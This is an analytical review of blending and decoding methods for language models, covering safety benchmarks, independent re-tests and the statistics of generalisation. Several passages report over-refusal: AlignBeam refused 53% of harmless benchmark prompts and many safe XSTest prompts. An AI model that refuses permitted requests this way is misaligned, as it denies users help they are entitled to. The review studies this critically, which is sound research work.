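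It isn't clear whether 13.1% is a multiple-choice accuracy. The paper calls it multiple-choice accuracy on MedQA in one place, but in the description of the evaluation, the 2,243 items are listed under ChatDoctor, a dataset in which doctors answer patients in free text, and the program judges correctness by overlap with the doctor's wording. Under that method, a correct answer in different words would count as wrong. The paper's other measures of similarity to the doctors' answers also changed little, but the score for shared words was already low (about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1), and a fluent answer can resemble a doctor's while giving the wrong advice.

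The GSM8K result is more informative because the baseline is high enough for a drop in accuracy to show. But both tests ran in a separate "utility mode", with one candidate, no judge and a more permissive prompt for the guidance model, while the refusal rates come from a different configuration. A real system can't switch to utility mode for harmless questions unless something first identifies them as harmless, so the 0.4-point loss doesn't show how much accuracy drops in the configuration that produced the safety gains.

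School maths problems also rarely sound dangerous, whereas a medical assistant gets harmless questions about overdoses, poisons and drug interactions. Unwanted refusals would be most likely on these questions. AlignBeam improved the medical model's judge score from 77.3 to 96.8 on 900 harmful medical prompts, but there was no matching set of harmless ones. Chawla and colleagues say that over-refusal rose for all five pairs but give figures only for the two general models. Of the models with a published rate, the wealth-management model is the closest to a specialist, and it refused 53% of the JBB-Benign prompts with AlignBeam.

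### What the extra safety costs to run

At the default setting, a reply from Llama-3.1-8B took 16.9 seconds instead of 3.3. The reported slowdown across four of the pairs ranges from 4.9 to 6.6 times. The 6.6 is for the maths model, but its printed times (5.6 and 25.8 seconds) give a slowdown of 4.6. Finishing all three candidates with the target model takes about 69% of the time.

A lower-compute version with one candidate and three mixed tokens takes about twice as long as the target model alone. Chawla and colleagues estimate that it keeps about 80% of the safety gain. Their experiment without the judge suggests that a single candidate can keep more than that, since always taking the top-ranked candidate raised refusals on four of the five harmful sets. The measured benefit of the judge was a drop in XSTest refusals from 46.4% to 40.0%, which may not have been an improvement because XSTest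 mixes safe and unsafe prompts.

According to the paper, AlignBeam takes about as long to run as Llama Guard, which took 3.9 to 6.0 times as long as the target. But the Llama Guard runs used the same three-candidate set-up as AlignBeam. A prompt filter can check the request once before the target writes anything, so this comparison overstates the time a filter needs.

The method works with larger target models. The same 3-billion-parameter guidance model raised Llama-3.1-70B's refusals from 16.4% to 87.3% on AdvBench and from 9.8% to 58.0% on Sorry-Bench. On OR-Bench-Hard, refusals rose from 8.2% to 30.2%, a larger increase than for the 8-billion-parameter model.

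### Safety results for other blending methods

Chawla and colleagues compared AlignBeam with four other methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Base. SafeDecoding blends the probabilities of tokens that both models rank highly. Contrastive decoding, like proxy tuning, uses differences between models' scores, and its top-k variant considers only the most probable tokens. The table gives judge scores with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the guidance model. It leaves out the top-k variant, which scored below ordinary contrastive decoding on all five tests.

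| Test | Target | AlignBeam | Contrastive decoding | Proxy tuning | SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 79.4 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 96.7 |
| HarmBench-Standard | 47.3 | 98.2 | 95.8 | 88.6 | 87.4 |
| HarmBench-Contextual | 40.3 | 87.1 | 90.3 | 87.1 | 72.6 |
| Sorry-Bench | 30.5 | 77.3 | 70.5 | 70.2 | 63.0 |
| WildJailbreak | 20.1 | 35.1 | 31.3 | 31.5 | 32.4 |

AlignBeam leads on four of the five tests, though often by only a few points. None of the methods handles WildJailbreak well, not even contrastive decoding and proxy tuning, which guide the whole reply. This is further evidence that the length of AlignBeam's opening isn't the only problem.

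AlignBeam's lead was much larger with a guidance model of only 0.5 billion parameters. It scored 72.3 on Sorry-Bench, while the others scored between 50.9 and 53.9. But with the same guidance model, AlignBeam refused 78.9% of the XSTest prompts, or about 355. At least 155 of these were among the 250 safe prompts (62%), because only 200 prompts were unsafe. The paper has no comparable refusal rates for the other methods, so AlignBeam may have scored higher partly by refusing more prompts overall, whether safe or unsafe.

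Chawla and colleagues left Nudging out of the comparison. They argue that it fails on specialist models because it needs some tendency towards safety in the target, but they didn't test this. Nudging intervenes when the target is uncertain, so it might still work on a specialist that is uncertain how to respond.

Fei and colleagues tested Nudging's safety on the harmful prompts in just-eval-instruct, using Llama-2, Gemma-2 and OLMo pairs from 2023 and 2024. They report that a safe guidance model greatly improved the safety scores of the pretrained targets. GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 (promotes harm or gives dangerous instructions) to 5 (refuses or redirects the request). A reply that is neither safe nor unsafe gets a 3, so incoherent text would probably get a 3, whereas AlignBeam's judges count it as fully safe.

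For this benchmark, Fei and colleagues raised the uncertainty threshold from the 0.3 used on the standard tasks to 0.4 for Gemma-2 and 0.5 for OLMo, because they found that it helped. The guidance model therefore intervened more readily here than in the maths tests. Their comparison with in-context alignment averages the five quality grades and leaves out safety, so it doesn't show whether a prompt would have made the targets equally safe. Their tests also didn't include a set of harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, and they caution that they haven't thoroughly evaluated alignment beyond following instructions.

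Gan and colleagues re-ran Nudging on newer models and found that the improvement depended on the model pair. Qwen guidance made the Qwen target worse on all six benchmarks, including the just-eval-instruct safety prompts. Pairs with more intervention tended to score worse on XSTest, but the relation was not significant on the just-eval-instruct prompts.

*SAFENUDGE* (Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich, 2025) proposes a safeguard that triggers while the model is responding to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its safety training. Users can adjust the trade-off between safety and normal performance. In principle, such a trigger could catch harmful content that appears after the opening of a response, which AlignBeam's mixing can't reach. It would also have to stay inactive on harmless prompts, so its false-alarm rate on the safe part of XSTest would matter as much as the number of attacks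 it stops.

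## Independent re-tests on wider sets of models

Researchers who propose a method usually also choose the models, tasks and baselines for testing it. Other researchers have re-run only a few of the blending methods, mostly as baselines for their own methods. Re-tests have been more thorough for several related techniques that also change a model's output without retraining it, and they found that the original claims held up less well on more models or against stronger baselines.

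### Outside runs of the blending methods

Proxy tuning has the best record in other researchers' hands. In Fei and colleagues' comparison with Nudging, even a restricted version of it beat its guidance model, which was on average the better of the two models, in all three families:

| Family | Guidance alone | Proxy tuning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 42.5 | 53.2 | +10.7 |
| Gemma-2 | 55.7 | 61.2 | +5.5 |
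| OLMo | 31.3 | 36.3 | +5.0 |

The comparison is approximate because proxy tuning was tested on 200 questions per task and the guidance models on up to 1,000. But Nudging's averages differed by at most 1.2 points between the two samples, so the gains are probably real. They are also more convincing because the team that reported them has a competing method. Zhang and colleagues' ThinkLogit, which uses the same formula, also improved results on long reasoning problems.

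Outside evidence on Nudging is more mixed. When Gan and colleagues re-ran it on newer models, the results depended heavily on which models were paired. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, their later paper, tested it on specialist models, where its largest gain was 0.03 on XSTest, or roughly 13 of 450 prompts. The paper does not report how Nudging affected the specialists' coding, maths or medical skills, so it may have weakened them.

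A gain of 0.03 is also small enough to depend on how much of each reply the judge is given. The paper's own method, CREST, scored 0.99 for refusing unsafe medical questions. Trimming the first few tokens from its replies before GPT-4o-mini judged them lowered the score to 0.96. In 24 cases, the judge labeled the trimmed reply unsafe but the unguided model's reply safe. In 17 of these, trimming had removed an opening refusal such as "As a medical assistant, I can't". Even with full replies, the judge once gave opposite labels to two replies with identical openings.

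An arXiv search in October 2026 found no tests of BlendIn or AlignBeam by other researchers. Both methods date from 2026, so outsiders have had little time to test them. BlendIn's results on the specialist models are not independent, because they come from its own authors.

### Gains that stay in one model family

DoLa (decoding by contrasting layers) tries to make a model more factual without a second model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and software can convert the output of any layer into next-token probabilities. DoLa finds the earlier layer whose probabilities differ most from those of the final layer, and scores each token by

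log(P_final(w) / P_early(w))

after removing very improbable tokens. The method assumes that factual knowledge emerges gradually, so that a correct answer should gain more probability in the later layers than a wrong one.

The DoLa paper reported results only for the Llama 1 family. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa on ten models from seven families. The table gives accuracy in percent on TruthfulQA questions with one correct option, and on FACTOR, where the model must identify the accurate continuation of a news text.

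| Model | TruthfulQA: alone | With DoLa | FACTOR: alone | With DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26 | 32 | 58 | 63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 | 29 | 72 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 32 | 76 | 76 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 | 26 | 51 | 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 32 | 76 | 76 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 | 37 | 69 | 68 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 | 25 | 67 | 67 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 | 34 | 83 | 82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 | 35 | 85 | 86 |
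| Qwen 2 72B | 44 | 39 | 82 | 82 |

On TruthfulQA, DoLa improved two of the ten models, left five unchanged and made three worse. On FACTOR, it improved three, two of them by a single point. Only Llama 1 improved on both tests. If anything, these results overstate DoLa's benefit, because they use the best setting that Da Silva and colleagues found for each model.

They also corrected an error in the original DoLa scoring, which added up the raw log ratios over an answer without first converting them to probabilities. This can favour or penalise long answers. On a version of TruthfulQA that allows several correct options, the correction reduced Llama 1's gain from 23 points to 11.

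Da Silva and colleagues suggest that DoLa fails because its assumption about layers is wrong. In the models they examined, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers started rising at the same layer, so comparing them with those at an early layer reveals little about which answer is right. This explanation doesn't apply to proxy tuning, despite the similar formulas, because proxy tuning compares two versions of a model instead of two layers. But blending methods can also work in some model families and fail in others, as Nudging did with Llama-3.

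The same paper tested two other techniques, function vectors and task vectors, on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Both turn a few worked examples into a set of numbers, which the software inserts into the model's activations when the model answers a new question without examples. The goal is to match the accuracy the model reaches with five examples in its prompt. The 11 tasks included finding antonyms, naming capitals and translating words.

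With default settings, function vectors reached at least 90% of the five-example accuracy in 20% of the combinations of model and task. Searching for the best settings raised this to 52%, compared with 35% for task vectors. The 52% is an optimistic estimate because the search tried eight vector strengths and eight vector sizes at every layer, with only 50 test pairs per task.

Da Silva and colleagues found no clear link between these failures and the models' architecture. Gan and colleagues also could not predict which pairs would work with Nudging or BlendIn. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier findings that, even within one model, steering activations often helps on average but does nothing, or does harm, on some prompts.

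### Crude substitutes for contrastive decoding

Some contrastive methods for image-and-text models use almost the same arithmetic as proxy tuning. Their purpose is to stop a model from reporting objects that aren't in a picture. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) runs one model on the original image and on a distorted copy, and computes

combined score = s_original + α × (s_original − s_distorted)

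where α sets the strength of the correction. The distorted image should make the model guess more, so subtracting its scores should reduce the influence of guessing. Self-introspective decoding (SID) gets its second set of scores by removing most of the image information, and instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) gets them from a misleading instruction.

The main evidence for these methods came from POPE, a benchmark of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half of which have the correct answer yes. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) identified two side effects that can raise the score without making the model better at recognizing what is in an image.

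One effect of VCD is that the model answers yes more often. In one set of questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model from 2023, answered yes only 39.2% of the time. VCD raised this to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. In another set, the model already answered yes 54.0% of the time. VCD raised this to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

Yin and colleagues tested how much this shift could explain by building two substitutes that do not try to correct the model's perception. The first adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The second changes the answer to "yes" whenever the model gives "yes" and "no" similar probabilities. The table shows their accuracy averaged over three models, all using greedy decoding on the same photographs.

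| Objects in the questions | Model alone | VCD | SID | "Answer Yes if possible" | Forced yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 86.6 | 88.5 | 87.2 | 88.4 | 89.3 |
| Popular | 85.8 | 86.9 | 85.2 | 87.1 | 87.8 |
| Adversarial | 84.0 | 83.4 | 82.8 | 84.1 | 84.1 |

Forcing the model to answer yes beat VCD in all nine combinations of model and question set, so VCD's gains on POPE are not evidence that it improves perception. These comparisons don't prove that VCD does nothing useful, but its results elsewhere are discouraging. On CHAIR, which counts invented objects in image descriptions, VCD raised the error rate from 21.6 to 25.4.

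The other side effect comes from a cut-off that removes tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. In one example, the model gave the correct answer, "No", a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%. Random sampling without the cut-off would be wrong 8.8% of the time. A cut-off at one-tenth of the top probability removes "Yes", so sampling always gives "No", as greedy decoding does.

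Yin and colleagues tested the cut-off alone, with random sampling. On questions about a second collection of images, it raised accuracy by an average of 1.4 points, compared with 2.0 for VCD, 1.2 for SID and 0.9 for ICD. They conclude that the cut-off accounts for nearly all of the contrastive methods' gains. That fits the results for SID and ICD, but the cut-off's gain is only about 70% of VCD's, and VCD scored higher than the cut-off alone in all nine comparisons. Ordinary greedy decoding, without the cut-off or VCD, can still be more accurate. On the hardest set, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 80.9% with greedy decoding and 76.4% with VCD and random sampling.

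A follow-up, *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026), extends the criticism to free-form text. It reports that the contrastive adjustment strengthens invented objects as often as it suppresses them. Replacing the adjustment with random noise left benchmark scores the same or improved them.

For blending, the shift toward yes matters most in safety tests. If every prompt is harmful, a method can score well by refusing everything, much as forcing a yes helps when a model says no too often. AlignBeam's fixed refusal prefix is a similar control, though its results suggest it may not have run as described. The shift matters less on school maths, where a general push toward one answer wouldn't solve many problems. The cut-off matters only when the software samples at random, which BlendIn doesn't do.

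We also can't assume that random noise could replace a guidance model, because a guidance model can add something from its own training, while a distorted image contains less information than the original. Random directions did not work as substitutes for Venhoff and colleagues' steering vectors either.

### Equal tuning for the baselines

Min-p sampling is a standalone method that uses the same kind of cut-off. It discards tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's, then samples from the rest. In *Turning Up the Heat*, Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) tested it on Mistral models and Llama 3 and claimed that it produces better and more varied text than the usual samplers. Their paper was the 18th-highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

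*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025), later retitled *Turning Down the Heat*, compared min-p with three other samplers on GSM8K. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, top-p keeps just enough of them to reach a chosen total probability, and basic sampling keeps them all. Temperature controls how random each sampler's choice is. The study tested nine models in pretrained and instruction-tuned versions at 31 temperatures, with six cut-off settings for every sampler except the basic one. It used about 6,000 A100 GPU-hours.

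A sampler tested with more settings has more chances of a lucky high score. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore drew the same number of settings at random for each sampler and recorded each sampler's best score. They repeated this 150 times for each number of settings from 1 to 100. Min-p generally matched the other samplers or did slightly worse.

According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the min-p authors objected that the prompt format suited only Llama models. Schaeffer's team had taken the command from the min-p authors' public notebook, but they reran the experiment with the standard format. The results were nearly the same, with min-p ahead on two of 12 models.

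The original tests with a language model as judge used about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, and ten times as many as for basic sampling. The min-p paper also reported the higher of two win rates for min-p (52.01% instead of 50.14%) and the lower of two for top-p (50.07% instead of 50.43%). Min-p's lead falls from 1.9 points to 1.6 with the higher figure for both methods, and to 0.1 with the lower figure for both.

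The human ratings had problems too. The min-p paper left out the scores for basic sampling, a third of the data. Schaeffer and colleagues made 12 comparisons in the setting its authors had told them to focus on. Min-p was significantly better in five, but in only one after correction for the number of tests. This undermines the claim that min-p was consistently better, but it doesn't show that the samplers are equal, because all 12 differences were in min-p's favour.

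The min-p researchers responded by adding the missing scores to their table and running a new human study with different settings, texts and instructions for the raters. Schaeffer and colleagues found that min-p scored highest only in conditions where its own text was worse than in other conditions, so someone who wanted the best text would have no reason to prefer it.

Unequal tuning is also a concern in the Nudging paper, though probably a smaller one than for samplers, because Nudging adds a second model that may contribute something new, while a sampler only selects from one model's probabilities. The concern is greater for BlendIn, because its lead over Nudging nearly disappeared on the full test sets.

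### A second model or more samples from the first

In mixture-of-agents methods, several language models answer the same question, and an aggregator, also a language model, reads their complete answers and writes a new one. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported a score of 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0 using only open models, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4 Omni. The benchmark measures how often a GPT-4 judge prefers a system's answers to reference answers from GPT-4.

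Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, tested whether the models in a mixture need to be different. They compared a two-layer mixture of six models with six answers sampled from the best of them, WizardLM-2-8x22B, using the same aggregator for both. WizardLM scored 53.1% alone, the mixture 59.1% and the repeated samples 65.7%. Repeated sampling therefore improved on WizardLM alone by about twice as much as the mixture did.

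The original paper included a similar comparison with a different result. Li and colleagues suspect that its repeated samples came from a weaker model, but the paper does not name the model.

They also tested three specialist models, for general knowledge, code and maths, in 13 different mixtures. Qwen2-7B-Instruct wrote the final answers.

| Test | Best single model | Best of 13 mixtures | Six answers from the best model |
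|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.2 | 68.9 | 69.0 |
| CRUX (code) | 49.5 | 47.0 | 50.8 |
| MATH | 69.6 | 67.6 | 68.4 |

The best mixture did worse than the best single model on code and maths. Repeated sampling beat every mixture on all three tests, though by only 0.1 points on MMLU. On maths, repeated sampling also scored lower than a single answer from the specialist, probably because the aggregator was weaker at maths. The maths score rose to 69.8 when the specialist also wrote the final answer.

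This comparison assumes that the user knows which model is best for each task. A user who doesn't know would naturally choose the model with the best average, which was the code specialist. Six of its answers averaged 59.7 over the three tests, and two of the 13 mixtures scored slightly higher, at 59.9 and 60.0.

Li and colleagues' results are also weaker evidence against combining models than they first appear, because some of the setups that took every answer from one model used another model to combine them. In the AlpacaEval experiment, WizardLM wrote the six answers and Qwen1.5-110B-Chat combined them. In an MMLU experiment with two models of nearly equal ability, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, Qwen always combined the answers. The score was 71.3 with six answers from Llama, 70.7 with three from each model, and 69.0 with six from Qwen, the only one of these setups that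 used a single model throughout.

Across about 70 combinations of models and temperatures for each test, final scores tended to be higher when the answers were better and when they were more varied. Quality had the stronger effect, especially on code and maths. In another MMLU experiment, Li and colleagues started with 30 answers from Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Adding Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model of similar ability, raised accuracy by about 2%, while adding a model about 5% worse lowered it by more than 1.5%.

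Of the four re-tests, this one comes closest to testing whether the second model is worth running, which is the main question about blending. It also suggests a stronger baseline than a single answer from the guidance model. Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to a model's size, so Llama-2-7b-chat could answer a maths problem about ten times with the computation Llama-2-70b uses for one reply. The most common of those ten answers might well be better than a single attempt.

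The analogy is weaker when the target model has learned facts that the guidance model hasn't. All the models in Li and colleagues' mixtures could already answer questions on their own, while a pretrained target may have learned the answer but fail to give it in a usable form. Sampling a small model repeatedly can't supply a fact it never learned. Proxy tuning's gain on TriviaQA, for example, probably came at least partly from facts the larger model had learned.

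## What a study would need to show that gains generalise

A claim that a blending method improves on its baseline can mean that the gain holds for new prompts from a tested task, for new tasks, for new pairs of models from tested families, or for untested model families. A study has to sample prompts, tasks, model pairs or model families, depending on which of these claims it is meant to support.

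| The gain holds for | What the study has to sample | Sample in an earlier study |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts | Prompts from one task | 1,319 GSM8K problems (BlendIn) |
| New tasks | Tasks | 11 (Nudging) |
| New pairs | Guidance and target models | 3 of each (BlendIn) |
| New families | Whole families | 4 (Nudging) |

A large sample at one level can't make up for a small one at another. The GSM8K problems are a good sample of school maths problems, but they are only one task. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured a similar effect on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each maths problem from a template. A model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between samples when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each.

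### New prompts of the same task

If two methods answer the same prompts, the comparison should be paired. Score each prompt +1 if only the new method gets it right, −1 if only the baseline does, and 0 if they both succeed or both fail. The average of these scores is the gain, and prompts that are easy or hard for both methods drop out. Let D be the share of prompts on which the methods disagree and δ the true gain. The variance of the score on one prompt is then D − δ², and the number of prompts needed is

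n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D − δ²) / δ²

This is a special case of the sample-size formula in Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of size δ.

Suppose the methods disagree on 10% of prompts and the true gain is 2 points. Then n = 7.85 × 0.0996 / 0.0004, or about 1,950 prompts. The methods would disagree on about 195 of them, and the new method would win 117 and lose 78. Without pairing, each method would need about 9,800 prompts if both scored around 50%.

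The required number depends heavily on how often the methods disagree:

| Prompts on which the methods disagree | To detect a 2-point gain | To detect a 5-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 780 | impossible |
| 10% | 1,950 | 310 |
| 30% | 5,900 | 930 |

(A gain can't be larger than the share of prompts on which the methods disagree.)

BlendIn and Nudging often choose the same token, so they probably disagree on few prompts. A blend and its guidance model running alone should disagree more often, so comparing those two, which matters most to a user, also takes the most prompts. Even at 10% disagreement, a study using all of GSM8K's test problems can reliably detect only gains of 2.4 points or more, and one using XSTest's 450 prompts only gains of about 4 points or more. Miller reaches a similar conclusion from different assumptions. In a worked example, detecting a 3-point difference takes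 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000.

Small test sets also make the usual error bars too narrow. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of test results from models whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the normal distribution contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The problem can be worse for small differences. In the best case for BlendIn's headline result, the method wins five of 100 prompts and loses none. That gain is significant under the normal approximation, with an interval of 0.7 to 9.3 points, but not under the exact test. For small samples, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals for single scores and Bayesian intervals for paired comparisons.

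All these calculations assume that the prompts are independent. When they come in groups, the variance grows by a factor known as the design effect:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between prompts in the same group. On one reading-comprehension test, where many questions share a passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. For XSTest's ten types of safe prompt, with 25 prompts each, a ρ of only 0.05 would give a design effect of 2.2, and the whole set would carry as much information as about 114 unrelated prompts.

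The adjustment depends on the claim, however. If a study claims only that a method handles these ten types of prompt, the choice of types adds no uncertainty, because the sample includes all ten. For example, Qiu found that error bars for a set of competition maths problems were far too narrow if they ignored the groups when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels changed between samples, but not when the mix was fixed.

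### New tasks

Variation between tasks can be much larger than the sampling error on any one of them. In the Nudging paper's Llama-3 results, the blend scored lower on average than its guidance model, and the difference between them had a standard deviation of 9.4 points across the 11 tasks. The 95% prediction interval for a twelfth task, a range that should contain its result 95% of the time, would run from about −24 to 20 points, and adding more questions to each task would hardly narrow it.

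The eleven tasks in the Nudging paper may also be less varied than their number suggests. Three are sets of school maths problems, and a method that helps with one will probably help with the others. A study of new tasks should choose them from different kinds of work, and count the kinds as well as the benchmarks.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes random variation, which shrinks as a study averages over more items or prompt wordings, from the effect of fixed choices such as the scoring method, which a larger sample doesn't reduce. Testing more prompts would therefore not have reconciled AlignBeam's gains measured by string matching with those measured by a judge. The practical solution is to score the same replies with each reasonable method and report all the results.

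Tests graded by a language model have a related problem, which is that judges differ in how much they favour particular systems. With only one judge, grading more questions does not reduce the error from this difference (Anand, 2026, *Ask Which, Not How Good*). Anand also found that, after adjusting for how judges use the scale, they disagreed 2.17 times as much across model families as within them, so three judges from one family provide less evidence than three independent judges would. When judges were asked to choose between two replies, the results depended much less on the judge, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first. Each pair of replies therefore needs to be graded in both orders.

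### New model pairs

To generalise to new pairs, a study has to estimate how much the gain varies with the models. A suitable statistical model is

gain(g, t, k) = μ + G_g + T_t + K_k + (GT)_gt + (GK)_gk + (TK)_tk + (GTK)_gtk + e_gtk

Here μ is the average gain over all guidance models, targets and tasks. G_g is how far the average gain with guidance model g is above or below μ, and T_t and K_k are the same differences for target t and task k. The terms with two or three capital letters are interactions. For instance, (GT)_gt is large when a guidance model suits one target unusually well. The last term, e_gtk, is the error from testing on a limited number of prompts.

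*DEPART* (2026), a study of language models across many languages, leaves out its three-way interaction because it has only one score for each combination and so can't distinguish the interaction from noise. A blending study can distinguish them if it keeps the result for every prompt, because those results show how large the noise term e should be.

The letters in the equation have to stand for random draws from a wider population. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) treats the questions as random but the models as fixed, which is right for ranking those particular models. A claim about untested models needs the approach of *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), which treats its seven models as a sample of the models one might have used. It also matters that the equation describes the gain rather than the raw score, because an analysis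 of raw scores can allow some pairs to score higher than others and still assume that the method helps every pair equally. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises adding terms called random slopes when an effect may vary.

### Why nine pairs can count as three

Consider a single task, and suppose the variances in squared points are 16 for guidance models, 9 for targets, 4 for their interaction and 1 for sampling error. (A sampling variance of 1 corresponds to about 1,000 prompts with 10% disagreement. The other figures are invented.) If nine pairs use nine different guidance models and nine different targets, the variance of their average gain is

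(16 + 9 + 4 + 1) / 9 = 3.3

If the nine pairs come from a grid of three guidance models and three targets, it is

16/3 + 9/3 + (4 + 1)/9 = 8.9

The grid samples nine interactions but only three guidance models and three target models, so its nine pairs are as informative as about 3.4 unrelated pairs (30/8.9). Doubling the number of prompts would reduce the variance only from 8.9 to 8.8.

A user with a new pair needs a prediction interval, because the average gain may not apply to that pair:

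average gain ± t × √(σ²_G + σ²_T + σ²_GT + σ²_e + variance of the average)

The σ² terms are the four variances above, and t is a multiplier that is larger when fewer models are used to estimate them. For the grid, a standard approximation gives about four degrees of freedom and t = 2.78, so the interval extends 2.78 × √38.9, or 17 points, either side of the average gain. With an average gain of 5 points, it runs from −12 to 22.

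Testing more pairs would narrow this interval, but to no less than about 11 points either side of the average, because the gain itself varies from pair to pair. With these variances, about 18% of new pairs would do worse with the method than without it, even though the average gain is 5 points. A large study could therefore estimate the average very precisely and still not show that the method is safe to use on an untested pair.

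We can apply the same calculation to Gan and colleagues' GSM8K results for Nudging. Their six pairs combine each of three guidance models with each of two targets, and the average gain over the target alone is 34 points. In an analysis of variance, the estimated variance is 131 squared points for the guidance model, 2 for the target, and 61 for the interaction and sampling error combined. By this estimate, the six pairs give about as much information as 3.5 unrelated pairs, and the prediction interval for a new pair runs from −22 to 90 points. A loss of 22 points isn't likely. The interval is this wide mostly because three guidance models and two targets are too few to give a good estimate of how much other models would vary.

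With three guidance models, the true standard deviation could plausibly be between half and six times the estimate. With eight, it could be about 0.7 to 2 times the estimate. Qiu found something similar when using pilot data to predict the precision of a maths test. Pilots with 15 to 24 source questions predicted it reasonably well, but with only six, the errors ranged from −38% to +20%.

### New families

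Ten sizes of Qwen are ten models from only one family. Models in a family share training data and methods, so G and T should each have a part for the family and a part for the individual model.

There are also few families to sample from. If a study draws t of T families and limits its claim to those T, the variance from sampling families is multiplied by 1 − t/T, the finite-population correction. Qiu found that leaving out such corrections produced errors of 13% to 35% in the predicted precision of a test. Testing eight of 14 families would cut this part of the variance by more than half, but only for a claim about those 14.

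Most users will care about models that don't exist yet, and the correction doesn't apply to those models. Developers change their training methods, so a random sample of today's model families may not represent later ones at all, as the reversal with Llama-3 suggests. The best test therefore uses families released after the researchers have finalised the method and its settings.

### How tuning inflates a score

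BlendIn's recommended tuning procedure runs six trials on 100 prompts. If all six settings were equally good, with a true accuracy of 50%, the winner would score about 6.3 points too high on average. That is the standard error of one score, 5 points, multiplied by 1.27, the average number of standard deviations by which the highest of six independent draws from a normal distribution exceeds the mean. (In the published procedure, one of the six trials repeats an earlier setting, so the figure is closer to 5.8.)

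This overstates the problem somewhat, because all the settings answer the same prompts and tend to be right or wrong together. If each pair of settings disagrees on a share D of the prompts, the part of the standard error that affects which setting wins is √(D/200). With 20% disagreement, that is 3.2 points, and the winner's score is about 4 points too high. With 10% disagreement, the score is about 2.8 points too high, which is still more than the 2-point gain in the example above. BlendIn's scores differed a lot between settings, so its inflation could be near the upper end.

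Scoring the chosen setting again on fresh prompts removes the inflation from picking the best score, but it only supports a claim about new prompts. To support a claim about new tasks, researchers must choose the setting using tasks other than the ones they test on. If the method is meant to be tuned for each task, tuning is part of the method and requires about 100 prompts with known answers. The baselines should get the same number of trials and the same prompts, which could supply worked examples for a few-shot prompt.

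In a grid of three guidance models and three target models, holding out one pair still leaves both of its models in the tuning data, each with two other partners. To test on a pair whose models are both new, the researchers have to exclude from tuning every pair that includes either one. That leaves four of the nine pairs for tuning and only one pair in which both models are new.

Qiu made a mistake of this kind in a first analysis and corrected it. The pilot and the test used different maths templates, but between 28 and 37 of the original questions behind those templates appeared in both sets. When the data was split again so that the sets shared no original questions, the main result hardly changed, but one secondary result got worse.

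### Baselines with equal computation

The study should compare a blend with at least these alternatives:

- the target alone, with the same stopping rule and repetition control as the blend;
- the target with a few-shot prompt written for the task;
- the guidance model alone;
- several answers from the guidance model, using as much computation as one blended reply;
- an existing blending method, such as Nudging, with equal tuning.

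The aligned counterpart also helps measure how much of the gap a method recovers, though someone who needs inference-time alignment may not have one. Gan and colleagues include the guidance model alone and Nudging in their comparison, but not a few-shot prompt or repeated answers.

If computation is proportional to model size, running Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B together on every token takes about (8 + 1.7)/1.7 = 5.7 times as much computation as running Qwen alone. A fair comparison would therefore let Qwen generate five answers to each question. On maths and multiple-choice questions, the software can return the most common answer. Open-ended replies need best-of-N, in which a reward model chooses the reply, and the reward model's computation counts towards the total.

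Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) include a baseline of this kind in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*. Their method builds a reply from short blocks of text, samples several candidates for each block and keeps the one with the highest reward, with more candidates for the early blocks. They compare it with best-of-N at N = 30 on eight models and four datasets, using 300 prompts in the main experiments. The method had the higher win rate in 31 of the 32 comparisons. The exception was Pythia-6.9B on GSM8K, where its win rate was 19.1%, against 21.7% for best-of-N.

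Blockwise search and best-of-N sample the same amount of text, but blockwise search scores every candidate block, while best-of-N scores each finished reply once. The reward model for maths had 7 billion parameters, about as many as most of the models whose output it scored, so blockwise search may well have used more computation in total.

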